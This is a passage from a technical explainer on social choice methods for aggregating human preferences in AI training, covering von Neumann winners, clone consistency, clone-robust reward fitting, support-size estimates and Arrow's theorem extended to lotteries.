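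s M(x, p) + (1 − s) M(r, p) ≥ 0.

M(r, p) equals −M(p, r), and solving for s gives

s ≥ M(p, r) / (M(x, p) + M(p, r)).

M(p, r) is never negative, because r uses only old responses and p does not lose to any of them. The bound requires the added response to have enough probability to make up for what the rest of the new lottery loses to p.

In the example with c, d, e and x, r gives d and e probability 1/2 each. Since r loses to c by 10 and x beats c by 50, the bound is 10/60, or 1/6. The actual share is 1/3. Shrinking all of c's margins by the same factor leaves the bound at 1/6, so a tiny edge over the old winner does not imply a tiny probability.

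For a given M(p, r), a smaller edge raises the bound. But a smaller edge may also lower M(p, r), because the new winner may keep more of the old one. Suppose c beats d and e by 10 each, as at first, but x beats c by only 2. The winner is then 5/7 c, 5/21 x and 1/21 e. Conditioned on the old responses, it is 15/16 c and 1/16 e, which loses to c by 5/8. The bound is (5/8)/(2 + 5/8), or 5/21, which equals x's share.

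In this family of examples, c keeps some probability as long as x's edge over it, m, is below 20, the sum of c's margins over d and e. The winner then gives 30 parts to c, 10 to x and m to e, so x's share is close to a quarter even when m is close to zero. c still has about half of the probability as m approaches 20 from below, but it has none once m exceeds 20.

The bound is exact when the new winner still uses every response that the old one used, because the new winner then ties with p. The bound is uninformative when the old responses in the new winner all come from the old support, since p ties with each of them and M(p, r) is zero. For E, the other responses in the new lottery are A and C, which were both in use before, so the bound is zero while E's actual share is 0.2.

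### Taking away a response that is in use

Removing a response that is in use is the reverse of adding one that comes into use. The winner has to change, because the old one gives positive probability to the removed response. If the winner is unique both before and after the removal, the lemma about odd supports implies that at least one other response must also come into use or drop out.

The four budget proposals show how much the outcome can vary. The third column of the table gives the lottery obtained by scaling up the old probabilities of the remaining proposals, and the last column gives that lottery's worst result.

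| Removed | New winner | Old winner, scaled up | Worst expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A alone | 0.5 A + 0.5 B | −20, against A |
| B | C alone | 0.2 A + 0.8 C | −2, against C |
| A | 0.8 B + 0.1 C + 0.1 D | 0.2 B + 0.8 C | −8, against B |

Removing C breaks the cycle and makes A the Condorcet winner, because A beats both B and D. Removing B also breaks the cycle and makes C the Condorcet winner, because C beats both A and D. B's probability falls from 1/6 to zero if C is removed and rises to 0.8 if A is removed.

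Removing A creates a new cycle in which B beats C by 10, C beats D by 80 and D beats B by 10. B therefore gets 80 parts, and C and D get 10 each. D comes into use because its one strength, beating B, now matters. In the original set D was no help, since A did better than D against every proposal.

Scaling up is the obvious shortcut for a developer who has to withdraw a response, for instance because it turns out to be unsafe. It rarely gives the exact winner, but its cost has a limit. Suppose the old winner gave the withdrawn response a the probability s, and let q be the scaled-up remainder. For every remaining response y, the old winner had

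s M(a, y) + (1 − s) M(q, y) ≥ 0,

so q loses to y by at most s/(1 − s) times the margin of a over y. For A, with probability 1/6 and a margin of 40 over B, the limit is 40/5, or 8, which is the loss in the table. Withdrawing a response that had a probability of 1 percent costs at most 1/99 of its largest margin over a remaining response. If the withdrawn response had most of the probability, the limit is too loose to help, and the developer should solve the linear program again.

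The lower bound on a newcomer's probability also applies to a response already in use, if we treat it as the newcomer. If C is the newcomer to A, B and D, A is the sole winner before C is added. The winner on all four proposals, conditioned on A, B and D, is half A and half B. This mixture loses to A by 20, and C beats A by 10, so C's probability must be at least 20/(20 + 10) = 2/3, which is exactly its probability in the winner. The same calculation for B gives 2/12, which matches its probability of 1/6.

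Pruning causes the same problem when an option is removed as when one is added. If the delegates had discarded D as unused and A then dropped out, only B and C would remain, and B would win alone, even though D beats B by 55 votes to 45.

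## Adding copies and near-copies

Halpern and colleagues note that a model's output tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer. So when a developer samples more responses to a prompt, many of them paraphrase answers already in the candidate set. Ideally, the number of versions of each answer would not affect the winner.

Social choice theorists call responses clones if no voter ranks any other response between them. Voters may disagree about which clone is best, but all the clones have the same margin against any given response outside the group.

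### Exact copies

Suppose the delegates in the budget example receive two versions of proposal C, called C1 and C2, which differ in one detail. All delegates rank the two versions together where C used to be, and 60 of the 100 prefer C1. The von Neumann winner is then

1/6 A + 1/6 B + 2/3 C1.

C1 gets the whole 2/3 that C had, and A and B keep their shares. C2 gets nothing because C1 has the same margins against A, B and D and also beats C2. If the delegates were evenly split between the versions, C1 and C2 could share the 2/3 in any proportion. Three versions that beat each other in a cycle with equal margins would get 2/9 each.

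Brandl and colleagues call this property composition consistency. A group of clones gets the same total probability as a single representative would, split among the clones according to the von Neumann winner of the group alone. Let b be the representative, p a von Neumann winner when b replaces the whole group, and q a von Neumann winner among the clones alone. The combined lottery gives each outside response y the probability p(y) and each clone x the probability p(b)q(x).

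This lottery has the same expected margin as p against any outside response. Against a clone x, its expected margin is

M(p, b) + p(b) M(q, x),

and neither term is negative, so the lottery is a winner.

Every winner on the larger set has this form. For any such winner, let q be the way it divides probability among the clones, and let p be the lottery that gives the group's total to b. If we average the winner's expected margins against the clones, weighted by q, the second term vanishes because q ties with itself. The average is then M(p, b), which cannot be negative because none of a winner's expected margins are, so p is a winner on the smaller set. If p gives b positive probability, then M(p, b) is zero and q cannot lose to any clone.

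A weaker condition, cloning consistency, requires only that the probabilities of options outside the group stay the same. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite, satisfies only the weaker condition. Suppose 20 of the 45 delegates who rank C first prefer C1 and the other 25 prefer C2. Random dictatorship then chooses C2 more often than C1, although it would choose C1 60 percent of the time if C1 and C2 were the only options.

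*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta et al., 2025) shows that the same gap exists for rules that pick a single winner. In its example with 12 voters, instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, elects one of two clones even though 9 voters prefer the other. For the same votes, the von Neumann winner gives the preferred clone probability 1/2 and the other clone zero.

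If there are several von Neumann winners, composition consistency applies to the whole set, but a program that returns only one of them can still be sensitive to copies. A common choice is the lottery with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread one. If two responses tie, that lottery gives each of them 1/2. Adding an exact copy of the second response changes this to 1/3 each, so the first response loses probability. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure of entropy that accounts for similarity between options, so that each group of clones counts once.

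### The two axioms that single out the von Neumann winner

Composition consistency and population consistency are together enough to identify the von Neumann winner. Population consistency requires that if two separate electorates both choose a lottery, the combined electorate chooses it too. The von Neumann winner satisfies this because margins add when electorates merge, so a lottery with no negative expected margin in either electorate has none in the combined one.

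Brandl and colleagues consider rules that assign a convex set of lotteries to every electorate. Each rule must be continuous, return a single lottery for almost all electorates, and choose the better of two responses when all voters agree which is better. They prove that such a rule satisfies population consistency and composition consistency if and only if it returns exactly the von Neumann winners.

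Both axioms are necessary. Random dictatorship satisfies population consistency but not composition consistency. Cubing every margin before solving for the winner gives a rule that satisfies composition consistency, so clones still cause no trouble, but it fails population consistency because the cubed margins do not add up when electorates merge. The theorem also depends on randomization, since no rule that returns only a set of responses, without probabilities, satisfies both axioms and the same background conditions.

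The difficult part of the proof is showing that no other rule qualifies. Brandl and colleagues suppose that a rule satisfies the axioms but sometimes chooses a lottery that is not a von Neumann winner. They show that in a whole region of electorates with a Condorcet winner, this rule would have to choose both the Condorcet winner and an equal mixture of several responses. This contradicts the requirement that a rule almost always return a single lottery.

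Contraction and expansion consistency follow from the axioms rather than being among them, because the von Neumann winner satisfies both. So a developer who accepts the axioms also gets the guarantees about removing unused responses and adding ones that fail the test.

### A copy that is slightly off

Two paraphrases are rarely exact clones, because a few voters will usually rank something between them. Consider 100 voters and five responses, c, c′, d, e and f:

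| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 49 | c and c′ in either order, then d, e and f |
| 49 | d, e and f, then c and c′ in either order |
| 2 | c, then d, e and f, then c′ |

Among d, e and f, the votes form a cycle in which each majority is 66 to 34. Before c′ is added, c beats each of these three by 51 to 49 and wins alone. The near-copy c′ loses to each of them by 49 to 51, but it beats c by 52 to 48. The new winner is

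1/4 c + 1/4 c′ + 1/6 d + 1/6 e + 1/6 f.

Half of the probability has moved to responses that previously had zero probability, even though 98 of the 100 voters rank c and c′ next to each other.

Composition consistency explains the result, because d, e and f are exact clones and act as a single response. The group loses to c by 2 and beats c′ by 2, while c′ beats c by 4. By the rule for cycles of three, the group gets 4 of the 8 parts, and c and c′ get 2 each. The cycle within the group then divides its half equally among d, e and f.

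Near-copies can move the von Neumann winner even in a large electorate. If a million voters produce the same margins, and only two of them rank anything between c and c′, the winner is the same as in the smaller electorate. Halpern and colleagues state that exact clones leave the maximal lottery unchanged, but approximate clones can change it no matter how close the approximation is.

The effect gets stronger as the margin between the two versions grows. If c′ beat c by 40 instead of 4, the group would get 40 parts out of 44, or 91 percent.

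This requires two conditions. First, c′ must beat c. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, in their robust lotteries, adding variants of a model that do no better than the original against any opponent leaves the probabilities of all other models unchanged. The same is true of the von Neumann winner, so adding an older, weaker version of a model doesn't change the other models' probabilities. Second, the contest with the other responses must be close. The margins of c and c′ against d, e and f differ by 4. If c had beaten those three by more than 4, c′ would have beaten them too and become the Condorcet winner.

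For a fixed electorate with a unique winner, adding a close enough copy of a response has little effect on the probabilities of the other responses. As the copy's margins approach those of the original, the winners can only approach lotteries that win when the copy is exact. By composition consistency, those lotteries give the other responses the same probabilities they had before the copy was added. How close the copy must be depends on how close the votes are, and no fixed standard of similarity works for every electorate.

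The win rate is more stable than the probabilities. Suppose the original's margin against each other response differs from the copy's by at most ε. If a developer keeps the old winner but gives the original's probability to whichever version beats the other, the resulting lottery does not lose to any response by more than ε. In the example, this means choosing c′ every time, which loses to d, e and f by only 2 votes in 100.

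### Near-copies under other voting rules

Other voting rules also have trouble with near-copies. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) gives two measures of how far two candidates are from being clones. α is the share of voters who rank another candidate between them, and β is the average number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed per voter to make the two adjacent. For c and c′, α is 0.02 and β is 0.06.

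Delemazure proves that no rule which follows the majority when there are two candidates can treat near-copies as it should treat exact ones, however small α or β is. The proof uses 2k + 1 voters and three candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| k | x, y, z |
| k | z, y, x |
| 1 | x, z, y |

Only one voter separates x from y, so for large k they are almost clones. The von Neumann winner is x, which beats y and z by one vote each. If x withdraws, z beats y by one vote and wins, though the winner should be y, the near-copy of x.

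A weaker requirement is that at least one of the two near-copies can be removed without changing whether the pair wins or which outsiders win. With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting fails this too, as do Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method, which use margins and handle exact clones correctly. With three candidates, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method pass whenever they produce a single winner. The von Neumann winner can fail even with three candidates, as it does with only c, c′ and d from the earlier example. There d has probability 1/2, but removing c′ gives c probability 1, and removing c gives d probability 1.

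These failures happen only when votes are close, and Delemazure's data suggest that near-copies usually do less harm. He examined 1,070 local elections in Scotland, 48 figure skating competitions and 2,581 small votes in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. None of the Scottish elections contained exact clones, but near-clones were common among candidates of the same party. Across the datasets, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the result, especially under rules that handle exact clones correctly.

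### Copies in reward training

In standard RLHF, even exact copies of a response can change the result, because each copy gives comparisons with that response more weight in the average win rates used for ranking. In the budget example, A has a total margin of 110 and C has 80. If we add four copies of A that tie with A and with each other, A's total stays at 110, but C beats each copy by 10, so C's total rises to 120 and it ranks first. The von Neumann winner still gives A and its copies a combined probability of 1/6.

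Copies can also help the response they resemble. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that under the Borda count, which ranks by average win rate, enough copies of b can overturn any win of a over b, provided at least one voter prefers b. Suppose 99 voters prefer a, one prefers b, and everyone ranks the copies just below b. Each copy adds 100 to b's total margin and only 98 to a's, so 99 copies are enough to put b first. The von Neumann winner remains a throughout.

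*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the problem in a model closer to actual training. Each annotator has a private reward for every response and chooses between two responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the response with the higher reward is more likely to win but not certain to. Each response also has a position in a feature space, such as a text embedding, and annotators give similar rewards to nearby responses. The data are representative, meaning that the observed win rates equal the true ones.

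A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any δ > 0, adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the fitted rewards by at most δ and gives the two near-copies rewards within δ of each other. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method, which fits one Bradley–Terry reward with a penalty on large values, lacks this property.

Their counterexample needs only an exact copy. Three types of annotators, making up 40, 30 and 30 percent of the population, produce a cycle: a beats b 64 percent of the time, b beats c 64 percent of the time, and c beats a 55 percent of the time. The fitted reward is highest for a. When a copy of c is added, it is highest for b, because b does well against c and a does not. The von Neumann winner gives a and c about 42 percent each and b about 15 percent. After the copy is added, c and its copy share c's 42 percent.

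Merging the data for exact duplicates would fix this example, but near-duplicates need another solution. Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of the feature space that is closer to it than to any other candidate. The fitting procedure then multiplies each comparison by the weights of its two responses, so a group of paraphrases together counts about as much as a single response in the same place.

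Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a unit square that has responses at three corners. The responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy gets 0.395 and the original keeps 0.025, so the pair's total rises only from 0.375 to 0.42. They prove that reward fitting with these weights is robust to approximate clones.

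They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weights, the averages hardly changed. The researchers built this case to show that the problem can occur, and they say it does not indicate how common the problem is in practice.

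The weights depend on a choice of embedding, distance and feature space. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the problem of finding duplicates with that of deciding which responses count as close. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) sets out general axioms for such weights and a method for constructing them in Euclidean spaces. The von Neumann winner needs no measure of similarity to handle exact clones, because the votes alone determine which responses have the same margins.

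Stable rewards do not guarantee a stable policy either. If two responses have nearly equal rewards, adding a near-copy can reverse their order while changing both rewards only slightly. Halpern and colleagues warn that training that strongly favours high rewards can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in probability.

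## How often a new response changes the winner

The earlier results determine which new responses change the von Neumann winner, but not how often such a response arrives. A simple estimate follows from them, though it is not a published theorem.

### The support-size estimate

Suppose n responses arrive one at a time in random order, and the winner on all n of them is unique and uses k responses. If the last response to arrive is unused, the winner was the same before it came, because removing an unused response leaves a unique winner in place. If the last response is in use, the winner was different before, since no earlier lottery could include it. Every response is equally likely to arrive last, so

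chance that the last arrival changes the winner = k/n.

If the votes are random too, k is replaced by its average. In the budget example k is 3 and n is 4. The winner changes if A, B or C arrives last and stays the same if D does, so the chance is 3/4.

The order in which responses arrive must be unrelated to the votes. Responses sampled independently from one fixed model meet this condition, as long as none repeats.

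The same reasoning covers a batch of m responses added to n existing ones. The winner stays the same only if all k responses in the final support were already there, so

chance that the batch changes the winner = 1 − (n choose k) / (n + m choose k).

Doubling a pool of responses from ten to twenty changes the von Neumann winner half the time if the larger pool's winner gives probability to only one response, and 89 percent of the time if it gives probability to three.

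These formulas count small changes as well as large ones. The response added last gets a probability of 1/n on average, because the n probabilities add up to 1 and each response is equally likely to be last. If three of 100 responses have positive probability, the last one added changes the winner 3 percent of the time, and when it does, it gets a probability of one third on average.

### Support sizes in simulated and recorded votes

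In the simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, the von Neumann winner gave positive probability to fewer than four candidates on average. At that rate, the last of 30 candidates to be added would change the winner less than 14 percent of the time.

Seedig (2014), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, simulated 51 voters choosing among 5 to 30 alternatives, with 100 runs per setting. He measured the bipartisan set, which ignores the size of majorities. In one of his voter models, every ranking is equally likely. In another, voters and alternative are random points in a square, and voters prefer the alternatives closest to them. In others, voters tend to repeat earlier voters' rankings, or make random errors around one or more reference rankings. In all of these models, with at least ten alternatives and reasonable settings, the bipartisan set contained at most a quarter of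 the alternatives on average, so the last alternative to arrive has at most a one in four chance of changing the set.

Supports are even smaller in recorded votes. Seedig looked at 354 tables of majorities from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and all but nine had a Condorcet winner. In those nine, the uncovered set, which contains each alternative that beats every other one either directly or through one intermediate, had at most four members. The bipartisan set always lies inside the uncovered set, has an odd number of members, and has more than one when there is no Condorcet winner. It therefore had exactly three members in each of the nine cases.

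The average over all 354 tables is therefore 1.05. The largest of the nine tables had 242 alternatives. If they had arrived in random order, the last one would have had a 3/242 chance, or about 1 percent, of changing the winner.

### When every vote is a coin flip

If the result of each pairwise vote is an independent coin flip, half of the responses are in use on average, as the earlier reversal argument showed. Scott and Fey (2010), in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*, give the full distribution, which Fisher and Reeves derived in 1995. For odd k, the probability that exactly k of n responses are in use is

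(n choose k) / 2^(n−1),

and for even k it is zero. With 21 responses, the average is 10.5, and a Condorcet winner exists only about once in 50,000 tables. The last arrival changes the winner half the time, however many responses there already are.

*The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* extends this to margins of any size, which need not be independent. The paper assumes that the winner is almost always unique, and that reversing all votes between any group of responses and the rest gives an equally likely table. Every set with an odd number of responses then has probability 1/2^(n−1) of being the support.

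The proof starts with an odd number k of responses. Because k is odd, there are weights, positive or negative and not all zero, that make the weighted sum of margins against every response zero. Under the two assumptions, these weights are almost always all nonzero and unique up to scaling. If they all have the same sign, scaling them gives a winner that uses all k responses. Reversing one response's votes flips the sign of its weight, so all 2^k sign patterns are equally likely. In two of these patterns all the signs match, so the winner uses all k responses with probability 1/2^(k−1).

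This lottery must also beat each of the n − k responses outside the set. Reversing an outside response's votes turns a loss to the lottery into a win, so each one loses with probability 1/2, and all of them lose with probability 1/2^(n−k). Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/2^(n−1).

Newcomers often change the winner here, but they usually beat the old one only narrowly. Suppose there are 1,000 responses, every majority counts as 1, and the old winner gives equal probability to 500 of the responses. The newcomer's expected margin against the old winner is then the average of 500 coin flips, each worth plus or minus 1, and typically differs from zero by about 0.045. A newcomer ahead by that margin wins about 52 percent of its majority votes against responses drawn from the old winner. A real winner's probabilities are less even, so the typical margin is somewhat larger.

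### Why the figures differ

Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, describe a sharp contrast between results for random tournaments and studies of real preferences. Much of this contrast arises because voters have rankings. If a voter's ranking is random and puts a above b, it puts a above a third response c with probability 2/3, because a is then more likely to be near the top. A response that wins one of a voter's comparisons is therefore more likely to win others, which isn't true when independent coin flips decide the comparisons, as in a random tournament.

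Even with only three responses, cycles make a new response more likely to change the winner. If coin flips decide each pairwise comparison, two of the eight possible cases, or 25 percent, are cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) instead draws at random the shares of voters who hold each of the six possible rankings, and finds a cycle about 6 percent of the time. With coin flips, the winner's support averages 1.5 responses, so the last of the three to arrive changes the winner 50 percent of the time. With random shares, the average is 1.12 responses and the last arrival changes the winner 37 percent of the time. Without any cycles, the figure would be 33 percent.

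The size of the support also depends on how the developer collects votes. If a different annotator judges each pair, no ranking connects the results for different pairs. If opinion is also evenly split on every pair, the results are independent coin flips, and the support contains half of the responses on average. If the same people each ranked all the responses, the support could be much smaller.

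Seedig also simulated voters who judge each pair separately and agree with a reference ranking 55 percent of the time. With 51 such voters, the majority agrees with the reference on about three pairs in four. Seedig describes this model as similar to coin flips. So even when responses differ in quality, noisy judgments of separate pairs can leave many of them with positive probability in the von Neumann winner.

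### Condorcet winners with few annotators and many responses

The chance that the last of n responses to arrive changes the winner is lowest, at 1/n, when there is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of annotators, at least three, the probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of responses grows.

The assumption is that each annotator independently draws a strict ranking from the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. The annotator draws the top response with probabilities proportional to the weights, then draws the next from those that remain in the same way, until all are ranked. The weights must stay between two positive constants that don't depend on the number of responses. If all weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

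With m annotators and n responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner is of the order

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. Liu and colleagues prove both an upper and a lower bound of this order. The exponent is −1/2 for three annotators and −2/3 for five, and it approaches −1 for large odd numbers. With three annotators, having 100 times as many responses makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely.

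For three annotators with equal weights, a rough calculation gives the same exponent. A response is a Condorcet winner if no two annotators rank the same rival above it. If each annotator ranks about r rivals above it, any two will have about r²/n of those rivals in common, so r can't be much larger than √n. One annotator ranks a given response that high with probability about 1/√n, and all three do with probability about n^(−3/2). Summing over the n responses gives a probability of about n^(−1/2) that there is a Condorcet winner.

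Because the weights are limited, no response in a large pool can come first in more than a small share of rankings. If the weights lie between 1 and 10, even the best of 1,000 responses comes first in at most about 1 percent of rankings. Limited weights are a doubtful assumption for a factual question, where most annotators might rank the few correct answers above all the others.

The result also depends on keeping the number of annotators fixed. In the Luce model, an annotator prefers one response to another with a probability equal to the first response's share of the pair's combined weight. If one response has a higher weight than all the others, it therefore beats each of them in the population as a whole. For a fixed set of responses, adding enough annotators makes it almost certain that their votes also have a Condorcet winner. With unequal weights, the theorem describes the votes of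 a small panel, which can form cycles by chance, depending on which annotators were asked.

Liu and colleagues also let some annotators have arbitrary rankings, chosen independently of the rest. With 101 annotators, for example, the probability still tends to zero when up to 49 of them have such rankings.

If there is no Condorcet winner and no pair ties, at least three responses are in use, so the last arrival changes the winner with probability at least 3/n. The theorem gives no upper limit. Liu and colleagues note that certain random graphs almost always contain a cycle through all the responses, and suggest that NLHF could therefore preserve preferences for every response. But if the votes are coin flips, all n responses are in use with probability only 1/2^(n−1) when n is odd, and never when n is even and the winner is unique.

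### Evidence from rankings of models

The LMArena data that Khalaf and colleagues used contain 37,109 votes on 23 models, and the von Neumann winner on the pooled votes puts all its probability on one model. If the models had arrived in random order, the last one would have had a 1/23 chance, or about 4 percent, of changing the winner. The real chance for a new release is probably higher, since developers try to improve on existing models.

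Pooling votes across languages can hide disagreement between them. English prompts supplied 71 percent of the votes, and for some pairs of models the majority on English prompts favored one model while the majorities on Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts favored the other. The lottery with the best worst case over the four languages uses four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. If that lottery is unique, the chance that the last arrival changes it is at least 4/23, or 17 percent. The chance could be higher because such a lottery can lose to a model it doesn't use, and removing that model may change which lottery is best.

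Khalaf and colleagues also prove that a lottery with a small support can have a worst-case margin close to the best possible. With margins scaled to run from −1 to 1, some lottery over at most (8/ε²) ln(4n) of n candidates loses to no candidate by more than ε on the pooled votes. They say this result backs up the small supports in their data. But the bound is too loose to explain them, since for 23 models it is at least 36 even when ε is 1. It matters more for very large candidate sets, where a developer could use a lottery over a short list of responses that is almost unbeaten, even if the exact winner uses half of the responses.

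Results for models may not hold for responses. A vote between two models averages over many prompts, so a model that is usually better can beat all the others. Several samples from one model for the same prompt are likely to be closer in quality, which may make cycles more common.

None of these works measures how many real responses to a single prompt are in the von Neumann winner's support. Liu and colleagues check their rate only on simulated rankings. Until someone measures it on real responses, the plausible rate ranges from 1/n, when there is a Condorcet winner, to about 1/2, when votes are like coin flips. With 30 responses, a developer could estimate the rate without waiting for new ones by collecting votes on all 435 pairs, solving one linear program to find the winner, and dividing the size of its support by 30.

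### Newcomers chosen to beat the winner

The estimate fails if someone selects new responses by how well they do against the current winner. Suppose a developer has 100 responses, samples 20 more from the same model, and adds only the one that does best against the current winner. This changes the winner whenever any of the 20 beats it. If the winner on all 120 responses uses three of them, the chance of a change is 42 percent by the batch formula. Adding one random response to the 100 would change the winner only 3 percent of the time, if the winner afterwards also uses three responses.

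Some training methods search in each round for a response that beats the latest winner. If the search finds such a response whenever one exists, every response it adds changes the winner, and the changes stop only when no response beats the current winner.

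## Arrow's theorem for preferences over lotteries

The axioms about clones and merged electorates concern which lotteries a rule chooses. Brandl and Brandt derive the same rule from conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow set out in 1951 for combining individual preferences into a collective one. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship satisfies his conditions. Brandl and Brandt prove that if the options are lotteries and collective preferences may contain cycles, exactly one rule that treats all voters equally satisfies Arrow's conditions. The best lotteries under that rule are the von Neumann winners.

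### Arrow's original theorem

Arrow studied rules that take a ranking from each voter and return a ranking for the group, whatever the voters' rankings are. The group's ranking must be transitive, meaning that if it puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z. He asked for three more things:

- If every voter prefers x to y, so does the group (Pareto optimality).
- The group's preference between x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
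- No single voter's strict preferences always become the group's (non-dictatorship).

With three or more options, no rule satisfies all of this. Majority voting on each pair fails because it can produce a cycle. Ranking responses by total pairwise wins gives a transitive order but violates independence. In the earlier example with three colours, two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green, which puts red ahead of blue by 7 wins to 6. If the first two people move green to the bottom, blue overtakes red by 8 wins to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank those two colours.

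The usual proof shows that power shrinks to a single voter. Call a group of voters decisive if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all its members do, for any x and y. By Pareto optimality, the whole electorate is decisive. Now split any decisive group into two parts, G and H, and suppose the voters have these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| G | x, y, z |
| H | z, x, y |
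| everyone else | y, z, x |

G and H both put x above y, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts x above z, then G has prevailed against all other voters, since only G prefers x to z. Otherwise z ranks at least as high as x, so by transitivity z ranks above y, and H has prevailed, since only H prefers z to y. By independence, the same part prevails on that pair whenever the votes on the pair are the same. A further argument, using Pareto optimality and transitivity, shows that this part is decisive by itself on every pair. Repeatedly splitting the decisive group eventually leaves a single voter, who is a dictator.

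The proof relies on transitivity, so economists tried weakening that requirement for finite sets of options. They found rules that were not dictatorial but gave some voters vetoes or had other serious faults. Others kept transitivity and replaced the finite set with a continuous range of outcomes, and the impossibility mostly remained. Brandl and Brandt make both changes at once. Arrow had noticed this possibility himself, writing in his 1951 book that anyone who can choose between two options can also choose a probability distribution over them, and that a broader concept of rationality might resolve the paradox.

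### What a voter's preferences must look like

Each voter now has preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of responses. Brandl and Brandt impose three requirements on both the voters' preferences and the group's.

The first is continuity, which means that a small enough change to either lottery does not overturn a strict preference. This rules out the preferences of a voter who always wants the lowest possible probability of a harmful response c, and looks at the probabilities of a and b only to break ties. Such a voter might prefer a to b, but would still prefer b to any lottery that gives c a tiny probability and a the rest.

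The second is convexity. If a voter prefers each of two lotteries to p, they must also prefer every mixture of the two to p. The same holds for lotteries they find worse than p, no worse than p, or no better than p. A delegate violates convexity if they prefer each of proposals A and B to C but, because they dislike uncertainty, would rather have C than a coin toss between A and B.

The third is symmetry. If a voter is indifferent between q and an even mixture of p and r, and also between λp + (1 − λ)r and ½p + ½q, then the voter must be indifferent between the mirror images of the second pair, λr + (1 − λ)p and ½r + ½q. For example, a delegate might rank A, B, C and prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better proposal. This delegate is indifferent between 2/3 A + 1/3 C and ½A + ½B, since each has a 1/3 chance of doing better than the other. The mirror images, 2/3 C + 1/3 A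 and ½C + ½B, also tie at 1/3 each.

Without symmetry, some odd preferences would qualify. With only two responses, a voter could prefer p to q exactly when a has probability above 2/3 under p and below 1/3 under q. That voter prefers a 70 percent chance of a to a 30 percent chance, but is indifferent between a 50 percent chance and either of those.

Brandl and Brandt show that the three requirements hold exactly when a skew-symmetric bilinear function φ represents the preferences. This means that the voter prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is positive, where

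φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) q(b) φ(a, b), summed over all responses a and b,

and φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). The number φ(a, b) measures how strongly the voter prefers a to b. In effect, each voter has a personal margin matrix and compares lotteries by the expected margin. Peter Fishburn introduced these functions in 1982 as a generalization of expected utility. A voter who maximizes expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) is the utility of p minus the utility of q.

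### Consistent choice without transitivity

Without transitivity, a finite set may have no best option, as in rock-paper-scissors, and economists often defend transitivity for this reason. But Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that continuous and convex preferences, even intransitive ones, always have a best element in a closed, bounded and convex set of lotteries, meaning one to which the voter prefers nothing else in the set. In rock-paper-scissors, the equal mixture is best.

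Choosing best elements is also consistent across sets. Contraction consistency holds because if nothing in a set is better than p, nothing in a subset is either. Expansion consistency depends on convexity. If nothing in X or Y is better than p, then no mixture of lotteries from the two sets is better than p either, because the lotteries no better than p form a convex set.

Brandl and Brandt's Proposition 2 also states the converse, that only rules that choose best elements in this way satisfy both conditions. The proposition assumes that the rule is continuous in a weak sense and that, from the set of all mixtures of two lotteries p and q, it chooses p alone, q alone or every mixture. These choices determine the relation, since p is preferred to q when the rule chooses p alone. Amartya Sen had proved a similar equivalence for finite sets, where the relation also has to be free of cycles.

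Stronger versions of expansion consistency would restore transitivity, because together with contraction consistency they are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference, which implies that a transitive relation explains the choices. Whether cycles are irrational therefore depends partly on how much consistency one requires.

### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

A social welfare function f takes a profile R, which lists every voter's preferences over lotteries, and returns a collective preference relation f(R). The collective relation must also be continuous, convex and symmetric. Pareto optimality now applies to lotteries. If no voter prefers lottery q to lottery p, the group must not either, and if at least one voter also strictly prefers p to q, the group must strictly prefer p.

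If all delegates in the budget example compare lotteries by which is more likely to give the better proposal, the 55 who rank A, B, C, D are indifferent between C and an even chance of A or D, because they prefer A to C and C to D. The 45 who rank C first prefer C, so Pareto optimality requires the group to prefer C.

To state the independence condition, let Δ(X) be the set of all lotteries over a subset X of the responses, and let R|Δ(X) be the profile restricted to those lotteries. For all profiles R and R′ and every subset X,

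if R|Δ(X) = R′|Δ(X), then f(R)|Δ(X) = f(R′)|Δ(X).

If each voter's preferences over lotteries on A, B and C are the same in both profiles, the group's preferences over those lotteries must also be the same, even if opinions about D have changed completely. The condition applies to two profiles with a fixed subset of responses, so it does not directly cover what happens to the best lottery when the set of responses changes.

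Brandl and Brandt call a social welfare function Arrovian if it satisfies Pareto optimality and independence. They also require anonymity, which means that the result stays the same when voters trade preferences. This is a stronger condition than excluding dictators.

### Why strength of preference has to go

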